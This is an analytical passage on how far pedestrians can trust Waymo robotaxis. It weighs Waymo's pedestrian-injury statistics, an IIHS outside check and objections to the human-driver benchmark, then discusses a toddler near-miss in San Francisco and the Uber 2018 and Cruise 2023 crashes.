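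Fowler's recordings are good evidence of poor courtesy at that crossing. A person who has stepped into a marked crosswalk shouldn't have to walk into a car's path to make it stop. But the way he tested the cars may have made failures to yield more likely. Someone who steps out and then stands still, watching the car, looks like someone who is letting it pass. If the software classifies him that way, the car will keep going while he waits for it to stop.

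The recordings are weak evidence about crash risk. If Waymo's explanation is right, the cars had detected Fowler and, given enough room, would probably have braked if he had kept walking. He had no safe way to check this.

Ionescu reports how many cars failed to stop but not how many stopped, so readers can't calculate a rate. Ionescu also doesn't say how human drivers behaved at the same crosswalk. A systematic count would include every approaching car, with or without a driver, and record how far away it was when the pedestrian stepped off the kerb and whether the pedestrian kept moving. Researchers would also need to repeat the count, because a software update can change how often a whole fleet yields.

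### What the injury records show

The most detailed figures on pedestrian injuries come from Waymo's own research. Its peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault.

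Waymo regularly updates the comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the 93 expected for human drivers. Three months earlier, Waymo had reported six such crashes over 220.6 million miles, compared with an expected 81.

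#### Where the 93 comes from

Companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. From these reports, Waymo counts its crashes in which anyone reported an injury, however minor. To calculate a rate for human drivers, it divides the number of injury crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

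Dividing by 0.68 to correct for unreported crashes raises the figure for human drivers by nearly half. Without the correction, the expected number would be about 63 instead of 93, and the reduction would be 89%. The correction is a national average for all injury crashes, so it may be too large for crashes with pedestrians, which people might report more often than minor collisions. Even so, the human figure would have to be 13 times too high for the difference to disappear.

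Seven is a small count, so chance could have made it higher or lower. The usual 95% range for a count of seven is 2.8 to 14.4. If we treat the 93 as exact, that range puts the true reduction between about 84% and 97%. Waymo marks the difference as statistically significant.

These figures cover injuries of any severity. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone, so the records show least about the outcome pedestrians fear most. Waymo does report 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone, inside or outside the car.

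#### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 977 incidents that companies reported between July 2021 and December 2024, then removed those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. They read the written descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

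Only 22% of all the crashes passed this test, and 15% of the crashes involving a pedestrian did. Companies evidently report many slight contacts that a human driver would not. If any of Waymo's seven pedestrian injuries were of this kind, its comparison with human drivers is biased against its cars.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. This agreement makes it unlikely that Waymo's result depends on how the company chose to count crashes. But these figures cover all crashes, most of which don't involve pedestrians.

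IIHS is also not fully independent of Waymo's data, because it used Waymo's published mileage. Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, so it can't show how often the cars crash. It finds that intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share for driverless cars, as expected from Waymo's figures.

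### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human-driver standard "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, a stricter standard.

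A pedestrian deciding whether to cross has good reason to care about how safe the average human driver is, because she usually can't tell whether an approaching driver is drunk. City officials deciding how safe robotaxis should be have more reason to ask for a higher standard.

IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's own analysis shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the difference may be that IIHS counted police-reportable crashes, most of which injure nobody. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also contribute. If San Francisco's drivers rarely report minor crashes, police records will make human driving there look safer than it is. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

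The results also apply only to the places and conditions in which the cars drive. Analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's benchmark comes from the same areas, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it limits what anyone can conclude about other roads. The president of IIHS says the cars are safer "on a limited scale" (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

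Within those cities, the figures can't separate day from night because the records of human mileage are annual averages. Waymo acknowledges that it can't use them to adjust for time of day. In its September 2026 announcement, Waymo gives stepping into a crosswalk at dusk as an example of when its cars reduce risk, but the 93% figure doesn't show how well the cars detect pedestrians at dusk.

The injury figures don't include near misses. Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touched its car, as police records do for human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists despite the good crash record. The cars may be braking in time but later than people expect, which would explain close calls with few injuries. The close calls could also be an early sign of crashes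 to come. It is hard to tell which without knowing how often human drivers have close calls.

#### Risk per mile and risk per crossing

A pedestrian needs to know the risk of one crossing more than a rate per mile, and that risk also depends on what she does. The 93% figure comes from streets where many people wait for robotaxis to pass or stop. If pedestrians read it and began stepping out when the cars were closer, injuries per mile could rise without any change in the cars.

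Still, the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers is too large for these objections to account for. Many of the residents whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed felt unsafe around AVs. Those who meant that Waymo's cars were more likely to hit them than human drivers were probably mistaken, but the injury figures give no reason to doubt anyone who meant that the cars were hard to read or didn't always let them cross.

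### A fallen toddler in San Francisco

A single frightening encounter can be just as hard to interpret. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that a two-year-old girl fell in a San Francisco crosswalk while crossing with her father in late August 2026. A Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. Her father rushed between her and the car with her stroller, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away.

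A father with a stroller said after an encounter with a Waymo car that his child "could have very easily been killed". The car seemed to have detected them and displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to see whether it would stop. Waymo said its sensors had detected them and the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

The 13 feet can't show who is right, because it is the distance left after the car stopped. It doesn't show how hard the car had to brake to leave that much room. These are two invented cases that both end 4 m from the girl:

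| | Slower car | Faster car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when braking began | 10 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Braking | 2 m/s² (gentle) | 8 m/s² (emergency) |
| Distance from the girl when braking began | 5.9 m | 5.9 m |
| Distance from the girl when stopped | 4 m | 4 m |
| Extra delay before braking that would have led to a collision | 1.4 s | 0.7 s |

The last row is the 4 m divided by the car's speed, because the car keeps moving at that speed until it starts to brake. The slower car had a large safety margin, since it could also have braked much harder. The faster car was already braking about as hard as a car can, and gentle braking would not have stopped it in time. Most people would call only the faster car's stop a near miss.

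A car that has just left a stop sign is probably moving slowly. If it pulled away at 1.5 m/s², it would travel about 10 m before reaching 20 km/h. This slightly supports Waymo's account, but it doesn't show whether the car would have stopped for the girl without her father's help.

The order of events matters most in judging whether the man made the car stop. If the car braked before he moved, he can't have been the cause. If it braked afterwards, it may have been responding to a man with a stroller, who is much easier to detect than a small child on the ground. Waymo said the sensors had detected "the pedestrians", but that doesn't show when the software recognised that one of them had fallen, or what it predicted she would do.

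The car's recordings should contain its speed, its braking and the moment it detected the girl. Neither account, as Maxwell reports it, includes these facts. Waymo is best placed to supply them but has the most to lose if they contradict its statement, so an outside investigator would need to see the original data. The passenger, who reported the incident to Waymo separately, might at least remember whether the car braked sharply.

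Even if the recordings support Waymo, the father acted reasonably. He had perhaps a second to decide, and his daughter might have died if he had trusted the car and been wrong. The yielding signal didn't prove the car would stop, since people in the Leeds simulator saw the same kind of signal on a car that didn't. If the car set off while he and his small daughter were still in the crosswalk in front of it, that was also inconsiderate, because it frightened them needlessly, however soon it stopped.

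The car touched nobody, so the incident will not count in Waymo's injury figures, whichever account is true. Teoh and colleagues mention a recent crash in which a Waymo did hit someone, a nine-year-old in a school zone, and caused minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, is examining that crash.

### Faults that nobody on the street could have seen

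Recordings can explain an encounter afterwards, but a pedestrian's past crossings may give her no hint of a serious fault.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to supervise the car, wasn't watching the road.

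A pedestrian who had seen Uber's cars stop for people at crosswalks a hundred times would have had good reason to trust them there. But the pedestrian would not have learned from those stops how the software handled a person with a bicycle in the middle of the road, or been able to tell from a glimpse of somebody in the driver's seat that the supervisor was distracted. The only available warning was that the car was not slowing.

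The pedestrian in the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco had no such warning. A human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which drove over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m), according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

The pedestrian didn't misjudge the Cruise car, because she hadn't chosen to cross in front of it. The car dragged her because of how its software responded after a collision, which hardly any bystander would ever have seen. Even someone who had seen a Cruise car pull over after a minor bump would probably have taken it as a sign of good driving, because careful drivers do the same.

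Crash records can reveal differences that pedestrians can't see. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, using about a million driverless miles by Waymo and three quarters of a million by Cruise. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often. A pedestrian who trusted both companies' cars equally would have trusted at least one of them too much or too little.

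The records would not have shown her the particular fault that led to the dragging. They are also incomplete. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage and no national rule requires them to. A pedestrian therefore can't use Waymo's 93% as a reason to trust another company's robotaxi, even if it yields to her every time.
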